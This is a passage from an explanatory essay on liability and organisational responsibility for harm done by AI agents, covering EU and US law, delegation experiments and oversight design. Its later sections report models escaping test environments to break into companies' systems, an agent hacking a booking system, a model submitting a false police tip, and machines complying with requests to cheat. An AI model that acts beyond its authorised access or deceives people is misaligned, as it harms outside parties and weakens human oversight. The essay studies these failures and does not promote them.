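F can never collect more than $10,100 in total. Under joint and several liability, a company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other, so the choice of rule determines who bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. Some states mix the two rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but several liability to pain and suffering.

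The choice matters even more if the court assigns a share to the fraudster. If the fraudster can't be found and is assigned 70%, several liability would leave F with little compensation, even though a check by G would have stopped the fraudster. States disagree about whether to assign shares to deliberate wrongdoers.

Sometimes a victim can show that several parties were careless but not which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. A victim of AI agents might use the same argument if two companies left out a safeguard and nobody could tell whose agent did the damage. But the victim would first have to show that both companies were careless, and without records that can be as hard as showing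 whose agent was responsible.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective, but not always that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product. Directive 2024/2853 settles the question for EU member states. In the Council of the EU's text, "product" includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and a developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business.

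According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. But a substantial modification makes an older product count as new, even one that results from an AI system's continuous learning.

F could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and only for death or injury, damage to property or loss of data. Money that an agent sends to the wrong account is *pure economic loss*, which the directive leaves to other areas of law, so even a private customer could not recover it under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses it causes.

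Suppose instead that Alice uses one of G's agents at home to tidy her files, and it deletes family photos she has not backed up. Under the directive, she could claim the cost of restoring them. She could claim nothing for files she used for work, even if she also used them privately. The directive would not have helped PocketOS either, since its bookings were business data.

Alice would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product may learn after its release and how other products may foreseeably affect it. The second factor could matter a good deal for an agent that takes instructions from other companies' agents, because its maker has to expect that some of those instructions will be bad. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

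The directive's recitals, which explain its rules, add that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The EU can therefore hold such manufacturers liable without deciding whether Matthias was right about the responsibility gap.

A victim can sue both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component in it. But the product's maker is liable for a component only if that maker integrated it, or authorised or consented to its integration. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consent.

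It is unclear how this applies when an agent chooses its own helpers. Suppose O is a commercial product that can hire any agent using an open protocol, and it hires P halfway through a task. O's maker could argue that it only made the connection possible. A victim could reply that the maker designed O to choose and hire agents by itself, which is much closer to authorising the result. The victim could still sue G over P, since P is a product too.

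### Disclosure and presumptions

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The court can keep trade secrets confidential.

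In some situations the court must also presume part of the victim's case, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules that aim to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Defect |
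| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumption about safety rules gives companies a reason to keep records. If EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product cannot do so, the court presumes a defect. Where no law requires logs, this presumption does not apply, and if G kept no log, it has none to disclose.

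The presumption for difficult cases may then help. A victim does not have to explain how an AI system works, or how its features make the causal link harder to prove. But she still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. If three companies' agents all had access to Alice's photos and none kept a log, she might struggle to show that G's agent was the likely cause.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after they released the product, unless it comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. They can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This *development risk defence* could be important for AI models whose behaviour surprises even experts.

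Under the directive, a manufacturer owes no less because a third party, such as a fraudster who cannot be found, contributed to the damage, but the victim's own fault can reduce what it owes. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable and can claim from one another afterwards. No contract term can limit their liability to the victim.

### National laws

EU directives do not apply directly to disputes between private parties, so each member state has to pass its own law, and many were late. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws and eight other countries had published bills, according to an updated survey by Covington lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*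 that Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman and colleagues found that Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries had kept the development risk defence, while Finland's draft left it out. Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information, but Finland's approach limits such orders to how companies present existing evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

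The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. A company like F, which the product directive does not protect, therefore has to rely on contracts and ordinary national rules on fault.

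### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls the law a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology evolves in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

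The law removes a defence but does not create a new claim, so F would still have to prove that G was careless or broke its contract. The forbidden argument can also be hard to separate from the permitted ones. G may not argue that it escapes liability because P decided on its own to pay the forged account, but it may argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen such a decision from an agent with G's safeguards. Both arguments rely on P's unpredictability, so courts will have to decide how much of the old defence G can still raise as an argument about foreseeability.

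AB 316 also has no rule for dividing a loss among several developers. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan considers a chain in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls an agent from company Z. The agents' interaction causes harm, and no human chose this combination. Srinivasan writes that the law does not specify which company loses the autonomy defence. Under the law's wording, all three lose it if each developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. But each can still blame the other two, because the law allows evidence of comparative fault.

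American product liability has a similar gap. Under the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a sound component is usually not liable for a defective product that another company builds with it. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed components and an identifiable assembler. If O selects P during a task, a court would have to decide whether O's developer assembled a product from parts that developer had never seen.

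### Handoff logs and allocation rules

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should act before such cases reach the courts, and makes three proposals. Every handoff between agents should leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A common identity standard should link each agent to its developer. Lawmakers should decide how developers share a loss when their agents combined without direct human authorisation. Srinivasan mentions three options for dividing the loss: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible.

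In Alice's purchase, the log would show that O sent three limits of $5,000 and never sent a total, which is strong evidence about the overspending. The log would be less useful for the fraud unless it also recorded where P found the account number. The TraceElephant tests showed that even complete records can leave the decisive error in dispute.

The presumption against the orchestrator's developer would give victims one obvious company to sue. It would hold whoever built O responsible for the overspending, which seems right. It would also hold that developer responsible for the fraud, which fits less well, until the developer proved that G's agents should have checked the account. If F had built O itself, F would start out primarily responsible for its own loss.

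Much of the technology exists. Srinivasan notes that the OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for tracing agents' actions and that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. In Srinivasan's view, a legal duty to use such tools is still missing.

### When models under test broke into other companies

In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent reached services including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic found that its Claude models had breached three companies during evaluations. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out that no settled rule makes the laboratory legally responsible for such a break-in.

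Nobody had authorized the models to enter these systems, so a delegation record could show only that the models lacked authority. It is unusually clear whom a victim should sue, because the laboratory built the model, ran it and set the task, making it developer, deployer and user at once. However, it is difficult to find a legal theory that fits.

| Theory | Could it reach the laboratory? | Main obstacle |
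|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Probably not | A model is not an employee |
| US federal hacking law | Doubtful | The law requires intent |
| Negligence | Yes, if its containment was careless | Proving the lack of care, and recovering purely financial losses |
| EU product liability | Probably not | The victims are companies, and a model under test may not yet be on the market |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Only if courts or lawmakers extend it to AI | Courts may consider AI too useful to treat this way |

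*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts said that intent is hard to establish for a model that acts on its own. The reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* would not solve this problem. Even if the model is a tool, and the laboratory could therefore be said to have entered Hugging Face's systems with it, the laboratory did not mean to enter them, and any aims the model may have are not the laboratory's intent.

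Negligence looks more promising for the victim. A laboratory might argue that it could not have foreseen the first escape, but each disclosed escape weakens this argument for anyone who runs similar tests afterwards. A laboratory that tests whether a model can hack has an obvious reason to plan for the possibility that it can. In California, AB 316 would also prevent the laboratory from arguing in its defense that the model acted autonomously. The victim would still need evidence about how the model was contained, and the laboratory holds most of that evidence.

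More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. They could investigate under laws on consumer protection, privacy or computer crime. Such investigations may uncover evidence, but they don't give Hugging Face a claim for compensation.

Once such agents are in ordinary use, it also becomes harder to know whom to sue. Axios describes an Australian user who asked his agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had not asked for a hack, the model's developer presumably had not wanted one, and a different company may have built the agent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the Bloomberg report that agents could do things that would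 be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable under current law.

### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law works better than new rules would. That position is hard to reconcile with Weil's warning, because if current law makes nobody liable for some of what agents do, the threat of lawsuits cannot deter it.

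Several proposals from late 2026 would change the law:

- According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable unless they reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. This is a fault standard for one type of danger.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

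None of these proposals had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act fits the break-ins most closely, since the laboratories did not intend them and the victims were outsiders. It might not help F, which chose to use the agents and so may not count as a third party. Trahan's draft could help F more if it covers purely financial losses.

### Who should bear the loss

These proposals reflect different views about what liability is for. Weil supports *strict liability*, which does not depend on carelessness. American law already applies it to activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

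Negligence and strict liability can lead a laboratory to different decisions. Suppose a test is worth $15,000 to the laboratory but, even with every reasonable precaution, carries a 2% chance of a break-in that costs others $1 million. The expected harm is $20,000. Under negligence law, the laboratory runs the test because it owes nothing if it has taken reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $20,000, which is more than the test is worth, so it doesn't run it.

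But if the test would also give the public safety information worth $50,000, strict liability would prevent a worthwhile test unless someone paid the laboratory for that benefit. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Strict liability also needs another rule for cases where several developers contribute to one harm.

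Very large harms are a problem for any liability rule, since a company cannot pay more than it has. Weil argues in a commentary for LawAI that AI harms should be traceable enough to particular systems and companies for liability to work, but accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter the largest harms.

A *fault* rule seems fairer to companies, because they pay only if they could reasonably have done better. It also gives them a reason to improve, and Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But victims bear the loss when an agent causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* describes such harm as inevitable, because agents' decisions are imperfect and neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate them.

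Fault is also expensive to prove while few accepted standards exist for what a careful AI company does. Anat Lior, whose proposal to extend employers' liability to AI was discussed earlier, thinks courts can sometimes avoid the technical questions. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. This works less well for P, because an honest human clerk might also have sent an approved supplier's payment to an altered account number.

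The law could also put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) and called that party the *cheapest cost avoider*. For the overspending, this is probably O's developer, who could have added a shared budget. For the fraud, it might be G, which could have called the supplier, or the payment service, which could have compared the account holder's name with the supplier's, a check it could run for every customer at little extra cost. Unlike counterfactual responsibility, this principle depends on what prevention would have cost as well as whether it was possible.

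The objection is that companies may not know in advance whom a court will choose. If G expects the payment service to compare names and the service expects G to call suppliers, both may do nothing. A statute or contract could assign the check beforehand, but somebody would have to update the assignment as the technology changed.

The party that can prevent a loss may be unable to pay for it. Lior thinks that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. Laboratories can usually pay and can spread the cost across many customers. But if M had to pay for every forged account that G's agents accepted, G would have less reason to spend $10 on a phone call.

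## Responsibility inside organisations

The law may require F, G or M to pay, but a company that pays still has to work out which of its own people should have acted differently. This is easier if the company decided beforehand who watches which agents and who can stop them. Suppose F never did this for O.

### The problem of many hands

F's investigators list everyone at the company who contributed to the $13,500 loss. An IT manager chose O. A colleague kept O's default setting, which gives every agent the full limit. A lawyer signed G's terms without asking how its agents check bank details. A clerk noticed that the supplier's details had changed and assumed that somebody had confirmed them. Each contributed a little, and none of them expected the loss.

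*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Investigators who blame individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, but blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

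Thompson thinks that investigators can hold individuals responsible more often than they usually do. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He is strict about the usual excuses:

- *"Someone else would have done it."* If this excuses one person, it excuses every possible replacement too, and then nobody is responsible.
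- *"I didn't know."* Managers need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.
- *"I had no choice."* This usually means that every option was unpleasant. Investigators should ask which options the person realistically had.

He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. The colleague who kept the default setting may well be responsible for never testing how O handles a total budget, even if nobody at F is responsible for "the loss of $13,500".

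Even after investigators have given everyone the blame they deserve, the harm can seem much greater than the individual faults combined. Thompson therefore proposes that organisations also assign responsibility for their own design. After a failure, investigators separate individual errors from structural defects. The organisation then names overseers, who must watch for such defects and correct them or recommend changes. If a similar failure happens again, people know whom to blame, even if many others contributed. Thompson admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people, but the overseers have precisely defined duties.

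Overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine. The person at F who knows O best is probably the IT manager who chose it, and who therefore has a reason to defend that choice. An outside auditor has no such reason but may not know how F's buyers phrase their instructions.

Thompson wants organisations to look for individual errors. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that naming them would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons for this choice but thinks it made the report less useful as a guide for later officials.

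### The nearest human

If nobody has assigned responsibility in advance, blame can fall on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

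One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the level was too high and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

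Alice is the human nearest to the buying agents, and her name is on the root grant. She never saw the supplier's bank details, so if F blamed her for the fraud, she would be a moral crumple zone. Whether it would be fair to blame her for the overspending depends on what F let her see. If O issued the three limits within seconds and recorded them only in a log, she had little control over them. If O showed her all three together and waited for her approval, she made a mistake by approving them.

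Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone does not specify how much control a person needs before blame is fair. She also chose accidents in which operators took the blame, so her cases do not show how often this happens. In experiments, the person who delegates is sometimes judged leniently.

### Blame after delegation

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 point each for the other two. A could also leave the decision to B, who then had to choose. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

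| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after A delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. A players seem to have anticipated this, as 56% of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice for A. In a ten-round version, the punishers did not learn to recognise this tactic, and A players delegated more often in the later rounds.

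Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility that assigns each player a share according to how much they raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose the chance that F would lose more than $5,000 was 1% at first, 2% after Alice delegated, 40% after O issued three full limits, and 100% after the second payment. Of the rise of 99 percentage points, Alice caused 1, O caused 38 and the buying agents caused 60, so under this measure they bear about 1%, 38% and 61% of the responsibility.

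However, the measure assigns no responsibility to chance, because only people can be responsible. If O and the buying agents count as dice, Alice is the only party left in the chain who raised the probability, so she bears all the responsibility. When A delegated to a die in the experiment, the punishers took fewer points from A than when A chose the unfair split directly, but more than when A delegated to a person. The experiment had no AI agents and only one hop, so it does not show whether people would treat a language model more like player B or more like the die.

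In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts for a user. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

| Story | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
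| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The same, but a language model plans the hack and a separate tool carries it out | 25 | 69 for the model, 78 for the tool |

People therefore treated an AI that chose its own methods much more like player B than like a die. Describing the AI as two components also halved the user's rating, although the user had done the same thing. If this effect continued along a chain, each extra agent between Alice and the payment would make her seem less of a cause. But the second and third stories went to participants in different studies, whose average ages were about 38 and 45, so part of the difference in ratings may come from who took part.

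Participants also rated the AI's developer as an important cause when the story said it had skipped security tests. Adding the developer to the story lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. In F's case, this suggests that mentioning M would lower people's ratings of Alice more than their ratings of G's agents.

These results seem to contradict Elish, since the nearest human got less of the blame. One possible reason is that the user in the stories only made a request, while the operators at Three Mile Island were employed to supervise the plant. Participants also knew exactly what each party had done, which reporters rarely know in the days after an accident. An employer that tells Alice to supervise O may judge her more like a plant operator than like the user in these stories. Carro and Lagnado did not test this, and their longest chain had two components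 of a single AI system, with no second company and no agents working side by side. Their AI also broke the law deliberately, while the buying agents were only careless.

### What people ask machines to do

Delegation can affect what people ask for as well as who gets blamed. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. In two studies with 597 and 801 participants, honesty depended heavily on how people instructed the machine.

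| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Managers at F could similarly tell O to get the lowest price by any means. If a buying agent then invented a rival quote to put pressure on a supplier, the managers could say they had never asked for a lie. F could make this excuse harder to use by requiring explicit rules wherever dishonesty would be profitable, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

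Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, participants were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. But when someone asked for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. Machine agents complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar task about evading tax. A reminder about honesty helped, but an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions, worked best.

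Köbis and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates may not hold for current agents. The findings about people's instructions do not depend on how good the model is. But every participant delegated directly to one agent, with a few cents at stake and no employer to answer to. The researchers leave teams of agents to future research. In a longer chain, a vague goal might give everyone a better excuse, or an agent in the middle might refuse to pass it on.

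### Owners and approval points

Organisations could apply Thompson's idea by giving each agent a named owner, a person who has to know what the agent may do, review its failures and stop it if necessary. O's owner at F could have tested whether O preserves a total budget when it hires other agents. G would name an owner for the buying agents. The two companies would also have to agree which owner is responsible for the handover between them, since each could otherwise assume the other was checking it.

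An owner who cannot change an agent's settings or switch it off is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they don't control. Owners also cannot get to know a thousand agents that exist for an hour each, so it makes more sense for them to own a configuration, such as "buying agents with access to payments", and answer for every agent that runs on it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The authority advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for them, and define checkpoints at which a human must approve an action.

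Approval helps only if the reviewer pays attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests eventually approve them by habit. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers monitored an automated system for failures while doing two manual tasks in a flight simulation. They noticed only about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. Reading payment requests is a different task, so these rates may not apply to F's reviewers, but an agent that is nearly always right could make them careless in the same way.

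Tomašev and colleagues therefore want routine, low-risk tasks to proceed without interruption, and a person to step in or justify a decision when a task is uncertain or unexpected. Suppose F makes 1,000 payments a week, ten of them to accounts whose details have recently changed. Reviewing every payment at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, but reviewing only those ten would take 20 minutes. The reviewer would also need to see that the details had changed.

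Attention also limits how many agents one person can oversee, which management scholars call the *span of control*. If each agent sends r requests an hour and each request takes m minutes to review, one person can handle at most

60/(r × m)

agents. With four requests an hour and three minutes for each, the limit is five agents, and the reviewer gets no breaks. If each agent instead sends one request in an eight-hour day, the same person could handle 160. A fixed limit on the number of agents is therefore a poor substitute for counting requests. F would also have to count the agents that O hires, since Alice started one agent and ended up with four.

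Reviewers may also lose the skills their job requires. If Alice stops buying chairs herself, she may no longer notice when a supplier behaves oddly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks an agent could have done, to keep them in practice. This makes the work slower and more expensive, and companies under pressure to cut costs may not keep it up.

### A firebreak between F and G

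Under a liability firebreak, either G accepts liability for everything its agents do, or the chain stops until Alice gives fresh authority. F would then not have to rely on its reviewers for everything, but F and G would have to agree on the firebreak before the buying agents start work.

The two options deal with different parts of F's problem. If the chain stops when O tries to hire the buying agents, Alice sees three limits of $5,000 and can correct the total. She still can't prevent the fraud, because nobody has looked up the bank details yet. If G accepts liability, the fraud becomes G's problem, but nothing prompts anyone to correct the total.

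The table assumes that Alice notices the mistake when the chain stops, and then authorises a single agent to spend up to $5,000.

| Agreement between F and G | Payments to the fraudster | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No firebreak | $13,500 | F, unless it can prove a claim |
| G accepts all liability | $13,500 | G |
| The chain stops for Alice | $4,500 | F, unless it can prove a claim |
| G accepts liability up to $5,000 per purchase, and the chain stops above that | $4,500 | G |

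The combined version works best for F. It also limits what G can lose on one purchase and gives G a reason to check bank details. But G would need to know that the three requests belong to the same purchase, so O would have to give all three the same reference number. G would probably also refuse to cover losses that F caused, for example by leaving its supplier records unprotected. The companies could then argue about the same evidence as before, although F would at least start with a promise of payment.

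The position of the firebreak matters too. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as making financial trades or deleting databases. F could let agents compare prices freely and stop the chain only before a payment. Alice could then see the account number, though she would still need some reason to doubt it.

The value of G's promise depends on G's ability to pay. Suppose one purchase in 5,000 ends with $4,500 in the wrong account. The average cost is 90 cents per purchase, which G could easily add to its price. But the losses would come in clusters. If 300 customers bought from the same supplier on the day a fraudster changed its details, G could owe $1.35 million at once. Companies whose agents run on the same model face a similar risk, because the agents may all make the same mistake.

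G could insure against this risk. The insurer would have little data for estimating such losses, so it would probably cap its payments and require precautions, such as a phone call whenever bank details change. F could instead buy its own insurance against payment fraud, and its insurer could try to recover the money from G. That would protect F even if G went bankrupt, but F would pay the premium for a risk that G is better able to reduce.

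Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the party doing the work deposit a bond before it starts. A customer that challenges the result within an agreed period deposits a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides any dispute that software cannot resolve. A bond of $5,000 from G would cover one payment even if G had no other money. But F might learn of the fraud only a month later, when the real supplier complained about an unpaid bill, and a two-week challenge period would have ended by then.

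They worry that agents competing on price will skip expensive checks, and that only wealthier customers will be able to afford reliable agents. They therefore want checks to be mandatory for some types of task, including financial transactions.

### A false tip and an 81-day delay

Owners, reviewers and insurers can respond only once somebody notices a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on 18 July indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

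The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering it, and most of the delay occurred because nobody had noticed the tip.

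Attribution was as simple as in the break-ins because only one company was involved. The tip probably did little damage, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But Anthropic's oversight did not stop the tip, which failed to reach investigators because it was labelled as spam. Detectives might have spent weeks on a more convincing tip before anyone could warn them that it was false.

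Thompson's approach would focus on how the test was designed. Its designers let a model choose its own tasks on live websites, where some pages were bound to contain forms that reach real people. Even without foreseeing a false murder tip, they could have seen that the model might submit something it shouldn't. Requiring approval before every form submission would have addressed this, though it would have slowed the test.

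Such incidents are hard to find afterwards when there are so many transcripts to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search left out some relevant transcripts, so staff did not discover a January break-in until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person working full time would need more than 75 years to read these at one minute each. The company therefore has to delegate much of the search for its agents' mistakes to another agent, and someone has to be responsible for that agent too.

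Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders even when nobody is reading the transcripts.
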